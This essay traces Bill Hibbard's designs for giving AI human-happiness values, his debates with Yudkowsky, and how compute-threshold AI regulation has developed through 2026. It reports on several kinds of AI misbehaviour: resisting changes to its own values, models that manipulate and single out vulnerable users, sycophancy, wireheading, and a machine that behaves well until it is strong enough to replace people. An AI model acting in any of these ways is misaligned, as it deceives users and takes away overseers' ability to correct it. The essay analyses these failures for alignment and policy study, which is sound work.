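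In the example above, though, killing the unhappy person improves the result under this rule as well as under the average, because the lowest score rises from 2 to 8. Hibbard therefore suggested that machines keep counting people after death, at the lowest possible happiness. The scores then become 8, 8, 8, 8 and 0, with an average of 6.4 and a minimum of 0, so the killing no longer improves the result under either rule.

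The two rules do not work together. People also die of other causes, and after the first such death the lowest score is 0 whatever the machine does. A machine built only to raise the lowest score would then have no reason to help anyone alive. Hibbard noticed a similar problem with living people whom nothing could console, but he offered only the hope that a superintelligence could console everyone. On 7 June 2006, he gave Yudkowsky a list of six conditions that avoids the difficulty by asking only that a machine give unhappiness more weight than happiness (Hibbard 2006, *Re: Two draft papers*). The dead then add a fixed amount to the total, and the machine can still improve it by helping the living.

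The 2005 essay also defined happiness more narrowly, as long-term life satisfaction, to keep machines from pandering to people's immediate pleasures. Hibbard thought this depended partly on how quickly a machine discounts future rewards. Suppose a drug gives 10 units of pleasure today and takes away 1 unit a day for the next 30 days. If each day counts half as much as the day before, the later losses add up to about 1, and the drug produces a net gain of about 9. If each day counts 99 per cent as much as the day before, the losses add up to nearly 26, and the drug produces a net loss of about 16. Hibbard wanted machines to give the future as much weight as in the second case.

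In 2004 Hibbard revised his design for the recogniser because he feared that a fixed one would go out of date as machines changed the world. He proposed two learning processes that run side by side. The first keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. The second learns how to act, and is rewarded for happiness as the first process defines it.

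He did not regard the details as final. People already argue politically about the distribution of wealth and euthanasia, and in 2005 he concluded that a political process would have to settle machines' values too.

### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky thought the machine would pursue whatever its recogniser counted as happiness, which might be something else. On 29 May 2003 he told the SL4 list that an imaginary drug called "euphoride" would satisfy Hibbard's design, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He thought the machine would appear to work until it was strong enough to replace people with the mannequins.

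Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex, not an intelligent mind. He argued that an intelligent machine would have a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. Babies, he wrote, start by loving their mothers for simple things like milk and warmth, and those simple values grow into much richer ones. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

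This example is flawed because Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice. A machine whose only reward comes from a recogniser has no other value that would lead it to reject the doll. It uses its model of the world to predict what will bring reward, so a better model makes it more likely to discover that dolls will.

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* in which he used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure. He told a story, possibly apocryphal, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it classified another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, however, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed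 the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence with a recogniser trained in this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

On 5 June Hibbard protested that he had never proposed a network like the Army's. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recogniser would be more accurate than a human and would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called the scenario contradictory, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. A passage in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the majority opinion among lay people.

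Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that nothing would be fooling the machine, because it follows the criterion it learned, whatever its designers intended. A galaxy of smileys looks foolish only when compared with those intentions. On 12 June he added that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any program can tell a photograph of a tank from one of a forest by checking whether the pixels match. But nothing in the pixels marks either photograph as a good example, so that information must come from elsewhere.

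Training examples only partly determine which concept a machine learns. A black-and-white picture of two pixels by two has 4 pixels, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible pictures. A concept sorts every picture into "yes" or "no", so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, the other six could each be "yes" or "no", so 2^6 = 64 concepts fit the labels. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), made the same calculation for a picture of 256 pixels by 256. It has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, and the number of concepts is 2 raised to that power. Each label halves the number of concepts that still fit, but any training set people could assemble would leave almost all the pictures unlabelled, so an enormous number of concepts would still fit. How a machine classifies new pictures therefore depends on how it generalises, which researchers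 call its inductive bias.

Suppose the teachers label smiling people "yes" and label frowns, cats, boats and cars "no". The concept "smiling person" fits all the labels, but so does "anything shaped like a smile". Nobody has labelled a molecular smiley "no", because there aren't any. While the machine is weak, it can only produce smiles by pleasing people, so both concepts lead to the same behaviour. Once it can build anything, they lead to different behaviour. Say a real smile scores 1, and a molecular smiley scores only 0.001 but weighs 10^-20 kilograms. The 70 kilograms of matter in one person would make 7 × 10^21 smileys, worth 7 × 10^18 points. If scores add up, even a very small error in the recogniser is enough for the smileys to outscore the person's real smile.

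In his six conditions, Hibbard suggested averaging happiness across people, which removes the incentive to make more and more smileys. But an average would not protect humans if the recogniser also counted smileys as people. The machine could kill everyone and make trillions of perfectly happy smileys. Even if the few billion dead were counted at the lowest possible score, they would hardly lower the average.

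In his best reply, on 15 June, Hibbard agreed that "classify" was a better word than "recognise", but pointed out that people agree almost unanimously that a smiley is not a human. A machine rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn this too. Later experience has largely supported him. The enormous number of possible concepts turned out to be a poor guide to which ones machines learn. Today's language models use words like "happy" and "human" much as people do, even in strange cases, and will answer no if asked whether a molecular smiley is a happy person.

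This does not solve the problem with the 2001 design, because there the superintelligence does not decide what counts as happiness. Relatively simple machines learn that first, and engineers then make the result permanent. A brilliant machine could therefore have a crude recogniser. What it later learns about people would improve its plans but not change its reward. When Hibbard replied that the recogniser would be better than a human by then, he was in effect proposing a different design. Even a very good recogniser may fail, because a machine that searches for the highest score is also searching for the recogniser's mistakes. Since 2013 researchers have shown that they can make a good classifier confidently wrong by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice.

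In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also considered a machine that recognises smiles without error. It could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. Hibbard's change from smiles to long-term life satisfaction avoids this problem, but life satisfaction is much harder to recognise than a smile.

Yudkowsky thought the 2004 revision, in which human agreement trains the recogniser, made no important difference. He wrote that the machine could make tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" This objection is a little unfair, because Hibbard's machine would listen only to the humans it recognised, so it would first have to mistake the speakers for people. But the recognised humans also help decide who counts as human, so an early mistake could reinforce itself.

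Hibbard fairly complained that Yudkowsky had quoted a view he no longer held. On 7 June he had rejected recognition that never changes, and he asked Yudkowsky to criticise the 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 passage because he thought it explained the idea most clearly, but he added a footnote that mentioned the revision and linked to Hibbard's reply. Hibbard wrote on 15 June that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. He did not think anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly for ever, so he could offer only a design that was "more likely" to work.

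### The error he conceded

The objection that eventually persuaded Hibbard was about real people. Robin Lee Powell, an SL4 subscriber, had raised a version of it in the same week of June 2006, writing that a machine could meet all six of Hibbard's conditions by finding people's pleasure centres and leaving them switched on. Hibbard answered on 8 June that most people would not call this long-term life satisfaction, so the machine would not either. Powell was not convinced, because a decent person refrains from doing this out of concern for what other people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine cared only about making them happy.

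Six years later, Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, accepted that the machine would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily. Someone altered to want very little might lead an active, sociable life and be sincerely satisfied with it, so even a perfect recogniser would count that person as a success. Hibbard noted that the AI researchers Marcus Hutter, in 2005, and Daniel Dewey, in 2011, had described the general problem. He gave up all the versions of the idea he had published in 2001, 2004 and 2008. He still thought the smiley argument was wrong, but now called it "moot".

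The 2004 revision had made this error worse, because a machine that keeps relearning what happiness is can change people and then learn from the changed people. A fixed recogniser would at least hold the machine to an old standard of happiness.

Hibbard could have conceded more, because in both cases the machine's reward comes from a measurement that it can improve more easily than it can do the job. The remedies differ, though, since a better recogniser would solve the problem of the smileys but not that of the altered people.

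AI companies now use a method similar to Hibbard's two-stage design. People rate a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the company trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Hibbard's distinction between immediate pleasure and long-term satisfaction fits this case well.

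Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues presented a more worrying result at a machine-learning conference the same year. They trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users. When only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a machine can understand what people want and still pursue something else. However, the models exploited a weakness in the users who gave the approval, as in the error Hibbard acknowledged in 2012.

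### Judgement by people as they are now

Hibbard's new design computes value from the machine's model of the world. It evaluates the future using the judgments of people as they are before the machine can change them.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011, published in a journal in 2012) explains how an agent's utility function could use its model of the world. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that an intelligent agent would tamper with its own observations if this raised its utility. For example, if a robot is supposed to keep a cold room at 20 degrees and its utility depends on the thermometer, it can hold a candle under the thermometer and leave the room cold. Hibbard's utility function depends instead on the temperature of the room in the robot's model. The robot predicts that the candle would produce a reading of 20 degrees in a room at 8 degrees, which scores badly, so it turns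 on the heater.

This works because the robot evaluates the plan before it has deceived itself, while its model is still accurate. The model must take account of the robot's actions as well as its observations, because the thermometer reads 20 degrees in both cases and only the robot's actions differ. Other researchers had already defined utility in terms of models that a programmer supplies, and Hibbard did this for agents that learn their models.

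To choose a model, the agent compares possible programs q that might explain its history h. It picks the one with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q in bits).

The first factor is the probability that the program gives to what the agent has done and seen. The second is larger for shorter programs. A program of 10 bits that gives the history a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores about 1 in a million. One of 12 bits that gives it a probability of 1 in 100 scores higher, at about 2.4 in a million, because its accuracy more than makes up for its length. Hibbard considered only programs with limited memory. Most papers in the field set no limit, which means no computer can always find the best program. With a limit, the search eventually ends, but it would take far too long to be practical.

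*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) added the human judges. One agent learns a model of the world, including the people in it and what they value, before a second agent starts to act. In simplified form, the second agent rates a possible future by averaging the values these people give it, which is the equal-we1ghts case of the formula in his 2014 book. It uses people's values from before it began to act. Suppose it could cure diseases, which people today would rate at 0.8, or rewire their brains to be delighted with everything, which they would rate at 0.1. Once rewired, they would rate their lives at 1. The old design would use that later rating and choose rewiring, by 1 to 0.8, whereas the new one uses today's ratings and chooses the cures, by 0.8 to 0.1. If its model of people is accurate, the new design also avoids the smileys, since almost no one today wants a galaxy full of them.

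Much depends on what the utility function refers to in the model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, shows that an agent can still choose to delude itself when its utility function depends on the state of the world. If the function assigns high utility to a high reward signal, an accurate model will predict that tampering raises the signal, and the agent will tamper. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his functions were different in spirit from the ones they analysed, and they thought that a similar argument protected both kinds from the simplest form of the problem. But a designer still has to find "person" and "values" in a model that the machine built itself, so much of Yudkowsky's question about categories remains unanswered. In his 2014 book, Hibbard acknowledged that errors in the model become errors in the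 utility function. He wanted the agent to keep updating both as it gained experience and computing power.

Present-day judges also bring the prejudices of their time. Such a machine built in 1800 might still be defending slavery. The values therefore have to change as people do, but an agent has a reason to resist. Suppose it values A at 1 and B at 0, and its designers plan to swap the two values next year. The swap would be a loss by its current values, so it will prevent the swap if it can. Yudkowsky warned of something very similar in December 2002, predicting that a machine able to modify itself would delete its own reward system because that system could only interfere with its current goals. Hibbard (2002) replied in *Re: FAI and SSSM* that Yudkowsky was probably imagining a crude learner without a model of the world.

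By 2014 he took the problem seriously. His book describes "self-modeling agents", which learn from their own history how valuable each action is, and he told Muehlhauser that changes in values are part of what they learn. Such an agent has no separate, fixed utility function that these changes could contradict. It might still try to influence people before it next learned their values. Hibbard also admitted that his utility function for human values would be very complex to compute.

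In 2019 Hibbard wrote that *Human Compatible*, a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, vindicated the ideas in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. Russell also wants machines to learn what people value, but he wants them to stay unsure, because an unsure machine has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. Hibbard's agent picks the single most probable model and acts as if it were true, so it has much less reason to do either.

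## What regulation did he propose, and could it have been enforced?

Hibbard wanted the law to permit superintelligence but dictate its values. From 2001 he argued for this by comparison with cars, household chemicals and biological weapons. On 29 May 2003 he drafted a rule: any learning machine capable of about 10^15 operations per second would have to start out with human happiness as its only value. A determined government could probably have enforced that rule for a decade or so, while machines that fast were rare and expensive. Today a single chip can reach that speed. Several governments now regulate advanced AI, and some use computing power to decide who must comply, but none requires companies to give their AI particular values.

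### Between a ban and no rules

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that humanity should give up intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because all three can copy themselves and get out of control. In the 2001 column Hibbard agreed about the danger but thought voters would never turn down "wealth without work". By 2003 he also argued that a ban would work only if the whole world stopped technological progress, because building an AI in secret becomes easier as computers improve.

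In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard predicted that companies would object to any regulation as an obstacle to that same universal wealth. On the slides for a later talk, he summarized his own position as "Regulated development, rather than ban or total freedom".

Hibbard modeled his proposal on product safety regulation. Car makers have to fit safety equipment and chemical companies may not sell certain poisons, yet both industries make plenty of money. He expected that a machine that loved everyone would pursue profits less ruthlessly, but that customers would still like it and voters would support the rules because they made the product better.

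Hibbard saw that the comparison fails on timing, because safety movements usually begin after a product has hurt people. Cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year when Congress passed the first major federal law on vehicle safety in 1966. With superintelligence, the public would have to act before the accidents, because the machines could "dominate the debate over their own regulation".

He wanted to ban intelligent weapons and cited the ban on biological weapons as a precedent, which he thought had been fairly successful and had come before any large catastrophe. That precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the 1972 convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret germ-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Diplomats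 have made even less progress on intelligent weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference agreed to start developing rules, but they had not decided whether the rules would be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

Hibbard did not expect governments to do any of this unprompted. The April 2001 draft of his first book included a chapter called "Public Education and Control", with a section on outlaws. In the published book, he placed it after a new chapter on current policy for information technology. Hibbard (2002) gave his shortest statement of the strategy in the abstract of the published chapter, *Public Education and Control*, writing that machines would serve everybody only "if the public understands the issues and asserts control over intelligent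 machine design". In May 2003, Hibbard told the mailing lists that the book also called for the people who teach young AIs to be well-adjusted, work under public monitoring, and pass the same sort of screening as people who control major weapons.

In the 2005 essay, Hibbard argued that regulation required a mass movement because democracies follow the popular will on issues the public cares about, while lobbyists usually settle the rest. He thought it would be confusing to organise around AI because people would fear unemployment, idleness and the implications for the human soul, but also look forward to free time, longer lives and perfect virtual reality. He identified two likely sources of opposition. Many transhumanists were libertarians who saw regulation as an attack on their rights, to which he replied that nearly everyone accepts rules for artillery and automatic weapons. The largest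 investors in AI at the time wanted an advantage in financial trading or a replacement for soldiers. He wanted the movement to watch both groups and demand regulation as their machines approached human intelligence.

Hibbard thought regulation might even help AI. In 2008 he posted a report of remarks by the geneticist Craig Venter, who blamed the troubles of genetically modified crops on too little transparency and regulation, and on irrational opposition from environmentalists. Hibbard thought the same reasoning applied to AI.

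### One enforceable rule

On 26 May 2003 Yudkowsky issued a challenge that, he said, no advocate of AI regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe singularity. Hibbard answered three days later. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement, and said that professionals would have to refine his ideas.

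Hibbard's proposed rule applied to any artefact that could perform at least N mathematical operations per second and could learn, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time. Human happiness had to be the artefact's only initial reinforcement value. A recogniser like the one in his 2001 design would supply that value, and experts in human behaviour would train the recogniser.

N had to be high enough to leave ordinary computing unregulated and low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person. Hibbard guessed 10^15, based on the opinions of various experts. Most weather models would be exempt at any speed, because they do not learn. The owner of a "mundane" learning program, one with no prospect of becoming intelligent, could apply for an exemption and accept inspections. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

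This was a serious answer to the challenge, because an inspector can measure a computer's speed and read in its code what the program rewards without having to follow a superintelligence's thoughts. In 2005 Kurzweil had written that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, replied that the answer was to design an AI that does not want to harm people. He was also right to propose regulating the designers, because such a rule would apply before there is a greater intelligence to evade it.

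One serious gap in the wording is that Hibbard didn't say whose happiness the machine had to value. In 2001 and 2002 he had asked for love of all humans, and he surely meant the same here, but a corporation could comply while training its machine to value only its shareholders' happiness. The omission is strange because his main worry was machines that serve their owners.

The word "only" in the draft rule would forbid building in a value for accurate prediction, though Hibbard wrote in his 2005 essay that intelligent machines will also need such values. It would forbid today's language models too, since their training begins by rewarding them for predicting the next word of a text. The word "initial" makes the rule too weak, because the draft doesn't stop an owner from adding a second value after an inspection.

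The definition of learning is both too broad and too narrow. A search engine's answers change every day as it finds new pages, so a large one would need an exemption. Most language models stop learning when their training ends. The rule would cover the training, but a company could argue that it does not cover the finished model, which is what people use.

### Certificates, informers and treaties

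Hibbard called enforcement a hard problem, but he thought it helped that people would have to enforce the rule only until the singularity, when the safe machines would take over. He described two approaches, which he saw as points on a spectrum.

Under the strict approach, only the government could develop learning machines above the limit. Hibbard had in mind something like the Manhattan Project, with contractors and several competing designs. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design. The project's enormous resources would also attract talented people who might otherwise join an illegal project.

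To find illegal projects, the authorities would start with hardware. Hibbard wrote that "Computing chips are widely available, but chip factories aren't", so a government could make the few factories build a control into every chip faster than N/M, with M equal to 1,000 or 10,000. With N at 10^15, that means 10^12 or 10^11 operations per second. The chip would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one tightly connected problem, and it would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales of such chips and supply them only to inspected data centres. Hibbard thought 10^12 operations per second would be plenty for pictures and sound, which were the main reasons to have computing power close to the user.

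Hibbard borrowed the method from TCPA, an industry plan to build security hardware into computers. A few months earlier, in his column on Standard Oil, he had attacked TCPA as the political equivalent of a chip in everyone's head and warned that such "limitations on individuals give institutions much greater control". His own version did differ, since it would limit only powerful chips and an elected government would control it. But whoever issued the certificates could still switch off a rival's computers, and the only safeguard he proposed against abuse was public vigilance.

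The police would also recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many people, some of whom will take bribes or fall out and turn each other in. Hibbard assumed that the police would be neither corrupt nor lazy, and counted on an aggressive public movement to make sure they did their job. Treaties would prohibit the military use of learning machines above the limit. International bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would coordinate regulation and inspection.

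The less strict approach kept all this but allowed licensed projects outside the government. Inspectors would work within each project's design team, and the designers would have to convince them that the machine complied. American nuclear regulators do something similar by permanently basing inspectors at every commercial nuclear power station.

The licensed version fits Hibbard's politics much better than a single government project, which would give one institution the only superintelligence in the country. The public had very little control over the Manhattan Project. Even Harry Truman, who was vice-president for nearly three months, got a full briefing on the bomb only after he became president. Hibbard again relied on the public movement as a safeguard, but people cannot easily put pressure on a project they know nothing about.

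He finished with three "wild cards" that could upset any plan. In the first, a new technology such as quantum computing lets anyone with $100 million build a machine capable of 10^30 operations per second. In the second, an AI project such as Goertzel's Novamente reaches human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, one ten-thousandth of the limit N. This is also the lower of his two speeds for a controlled chip, so one ordinary chip could run a mind and the scheme would fail. In the third, Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hires brilliant designers. Each console could do about 6 × 10^9 operations per second, so together they would reach 6 × 10^15, six times the limit, without using any controlled chips.

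Hibbard did not claim to have answers to these questions, and said that any strategy would have to adapt. He also feared that frightened governments might fight one another over AI. Whether or not his rule could work, he wanted the public to consent to what was happening, because people resist changes forced on them.

### Nine objections

Three days before he drafted the rule, Hibbard answered nine objections to regulation, six general and three about his choice of values. One of the nine was that government employees are too stupid to understand AI designs. He called this an ignorant prejudice and pointed to the scientists of the Manhattan Project and those finding cures for diseases. He argued that designers would have to explain their work well enough to satisfy the regulator, and that if some refused, others just as clever would cooperate.

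Hibbard was largely right about staffing. Since 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute has hired capable researchers and tested leading companies' models. But he did not foresee that designers would fail to understand their own machines. A modern model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can tell what its aims are by examining them. The company should still bear the burden of proof, but it cannot yet supply the kind of proof Hibbard had in mind.

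He gave the same answer to people who said that nobody can trust a mind whose thoughts they cannot follow. He agreed that no one can trace an AI's thoughts in detail, but argued that it will try to satisfy its reinforcement values, so regulators need to check only those values and the accuracy of its learning. Safe AIs would design the later machines that are too advanced for any human regulator, and would check one another's work. The safety of these later machines then depends on the first one, because if inspectors approve a first machine with a subtle fault in its values, it may pass the fault on to its successors and approve those too.

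The most important objection is that regulation would slow law-abiding projects and let an outlaw win. Hibbard replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers, experts and network connections, while a government could spend almost without limit. He put the American economy at $10 trillion a year and the federal budget at $2.3 trillion, and could imagine a safe-AI project on that scale.

This seems to contradict his case against a ban, which was that nobody can stop outlaws. The difference is time. Suppose that, under any policy, outlaws have a 2 per cent chance each year of building a superintelligence. Over ten years their total chance is

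1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 per cent,

and over a hundred years it is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent.

Unlike a ban, which has to hold forever, regulation has to hold only until the licensed or government project succeeds. After that, Hibbard argued in 2005, regulated superintelligent machines could detect outlaw technology themselves. This is a good reply to Joy, but it works only if the public wins the race to build such a machine and the machine really is safe. It also gives that machine the job of policing everyone else.

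Hibbard conceded that an outlaw could use AI to destroy the world with self-copying nanomachines. He thought regulation would raise that risk only slightly, whereas he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0". He gave reasons to worry about unregulated AI, but none that support so high a probability.

His weakest answer was about foreign countries. He called it a "disturbing problem" that some might not regulate, but he hoped that democracies would develop superintelligence first because they were richer, and said that other forms of government were gradually disappearing. Those governments have not disappeared, and Freedom House, which rates political rights around the world, has recorded a decline every year since 2006. The main rivals to American AI companies are now companies in China.

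His point about chip factories has held up much better. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. In October 2022 the United States used this concentration to restrict sales to China of chips that could perform more than roughly 3 × 10^14 operations per second and also exchange data quickly. Enforcement has been patchy. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

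He thought regulation would be "counter-productive" until some project achieved a breakthrough, which he expected to be decades off. But he thought the movement had to start early so that the public would be ready.

### What happened to 10^15

Hibbard linked to a photograph of Japan's Earth Simulator as an example of the kind of place where machine intelligence would first appear. The Earth Simulator was then the fastest computer in the world, at 4 × 10^13 operations per second. His limit was 25 times higher, so in May 2003 the rule would not have applied to any single machine.

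In September 2007 Folding@home, a network of volunteers' computers that simulates proteins, passed 10^15 operations per second, largely thanks to PlayStation 3 consoles. It would have escaped Hibbard's controls, because a protein simulation does not learn and because the chips he proposed would detect only tightly connected work. Roadrunner, the first supercomputer to sustain that speed, followed in 2008 and cost roughly $100 million. In 2017 the chip company Nvidia sold an eight-processor machine that was nearly as fast for $149,000. In 2022 it released the H100, a single data-centre chip that reaches about 10^15 operations per second.

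Hibbard also did not specify the numerical precision at which operations should be counted, so the same chip could be legal or illegal depending on which precision a court used. The Earth Simulator and Roadrunner worked with 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses less precise numbers of 16 bits or fewer. At 64 bits, an H100 performs fewer than 10^14 operations per second.

His chip controls would now cover smartphones. Apple rates the AI processor in the 2023 iPhone 15 Pro at 3.5 × 10^13 operations per second, 35 times the speed he thought sufficient for home use. Under the stricter sales rule, only inspected data centres could buy that chip. Twenty-nine of these phones would together reach N.

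Regulators could raise N, and others have since chosen their own thresholds for computing power. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is 100,000 times Hibbard's limit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips perform about 8 × 10^15 operations per second, which is close to the guess that Hibbard had sent Yudkowsky 22 years earlier.

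Most current laws measure a different quantity, the total number of operations that go into training a model. Speed and total are related like the speed of a car and the length of a journey. A common legal threshold is 10^26 operations. A machine running at exactly Hibbard's limit would need

10^26 / 10^15 = 10^11 seconds,

or about 3,200 years, to perform that many. To finish in 100 days, a company would need about 11,600 such machines at full speed, and more in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

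A limit on training does not restrict what people can do with a model afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one word or part of a word. A machine at Hibbard's limit could therefore produce up to 5,000 words or parts of words per second. Hibbard expected a superintelligence to go on learning for as long as it ran, so he saw no need for separate rules on building and running it. Companies now train a model once and run it on thousands of machines, so the amount of computation used for training and the amount used for running the model both matter.

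### The law in 2026

The main laws that use a training threshold compare with the 2003 draft as follows.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's draft (2003) | Learning machines at 10^15 operations per second or more | Human happiness as the only initial value; review of designs |
| EU AI Act (strictest duties for general-purpose models) | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations in total | Safety testing, measures to reduce serious risks, incident reports |
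| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same thresholds as California | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |

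The thresholds are already out of date. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California defines a frontier model by that figure, so a model below it can escape the state's reporting duties however capable it is. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had done more than anything else to improve models in recent years. Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years, below the European threshold as well.

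This is a slower version of Hibbard's wild card about Novamente. Any fixed threshold, whether for speed or total training computation, will eventually miss dangerous machines. The European law partly remedies this by letting the European Commission apply the strictest duties to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

The nearest equivalent to Hibbard's licensed version is in Washington. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that this amounts to licensing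 in practice. Hibbard would probably not have approved of the way officials use it, because he wanted inspectors to apply a public rule under pressure from voters. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the government would not disclose how the system works. Illinois has come closer to his idea of outside inspection. It will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

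Companies have also acted roughly as Hibbard predicted they would on an issue that had not yet engaged the wider public. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which became law a year later, mostly requires disclosure. Its sponsors were a few small advocacy groups, with no movement comparable to the environmental movement behind them. Meanwhile, technology investors and executives put more than $100 million into a political fund to fight strict state rules on AI.

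None of these laws requires a machine to value anyone's happiness. But the European act bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm, which addresses one of Hibbard's main fears. It also bans most systems that read emotions at work or in school, including part of the design Hibbard wanted to make compulsory.

Hibbard later put more emphasis on disclosure. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2017) responded to a newspaper article that wanted to stop AI from keeping or passing on confidential information without permission. He argued that people cannot control how others use their information unless they know what is happening to it, and that this requires "disclosure of the purpose and means of A. I. systems". In June 2025 he added Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for transparency to the list on his website. The American state laws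 partly cover the means, since companies have to publish how they test for catastrophic risks. They do much less about purpose, since a company can meet every requirement of SB 53 with a model built entirely to enrich its shareholders.

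## Why did the Singularity Institute reject regulation, and how did Hibbard answer?

The Singularity Institute rejected regulation because Yudkowsky thought that the main danger was a well-meaning researcher's mistake and that no government could tell a safe design from a fatal one. Hibbard answered that rich organisations would build machines to serve their own interests unless voters stopped them. The two men argued about this on the AGI and SL4 mailing lists for most of May 2003, and Hibbard returned to it in December 2005. Yudkowsky was right about the danger of writing one theory of safety into law, but his claim that there was "nothing to fight over" has held up badly.

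### A law nobody could write

Yudkowsky (2001) set out most of the institute's case in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, two years before the argument with Hibbard. The almost book-length paper provided the background for the institute's shorter guidelines on Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky expected a legislature or committee to enforce whatever rules sounded most plausible to it. Most public discussion was about Asimov's laws or ways to restrain AIs, and people who wanted to make a feature compulsory always wanted it to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable". His own design instead let the AI examine and rewrite its own goals, so that it could correct its programmers' mistakes. He feared that legislators would mistake this ability for a loophole and ban it.

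Yudkowsky also argued that inspectors could confirm a program's structure, but not that its programmers had been honest with themselves while teaching it. He compared this to a law requiring modular code, meaning code in self-contained parts. Someone who doesn't understand the idea can still write code that looks modular. He concluded that nobody could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a Friendly AI.

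Yudkowsky also argued against review boards. If five leading projects had competence scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and the board scored 5, the board might improve the weakest project but would also impose its ideas on four more competent ones. This assumes that a reviewer must be more able than the person being reviewed, which isn't true. An editor who could never have written a book can still find mistakes in it. Yudkowsky gave the reason himself in the same paper's list of frequently asked questions, where he said that people rationalise their own errors and that an outside mind is harder to fool.

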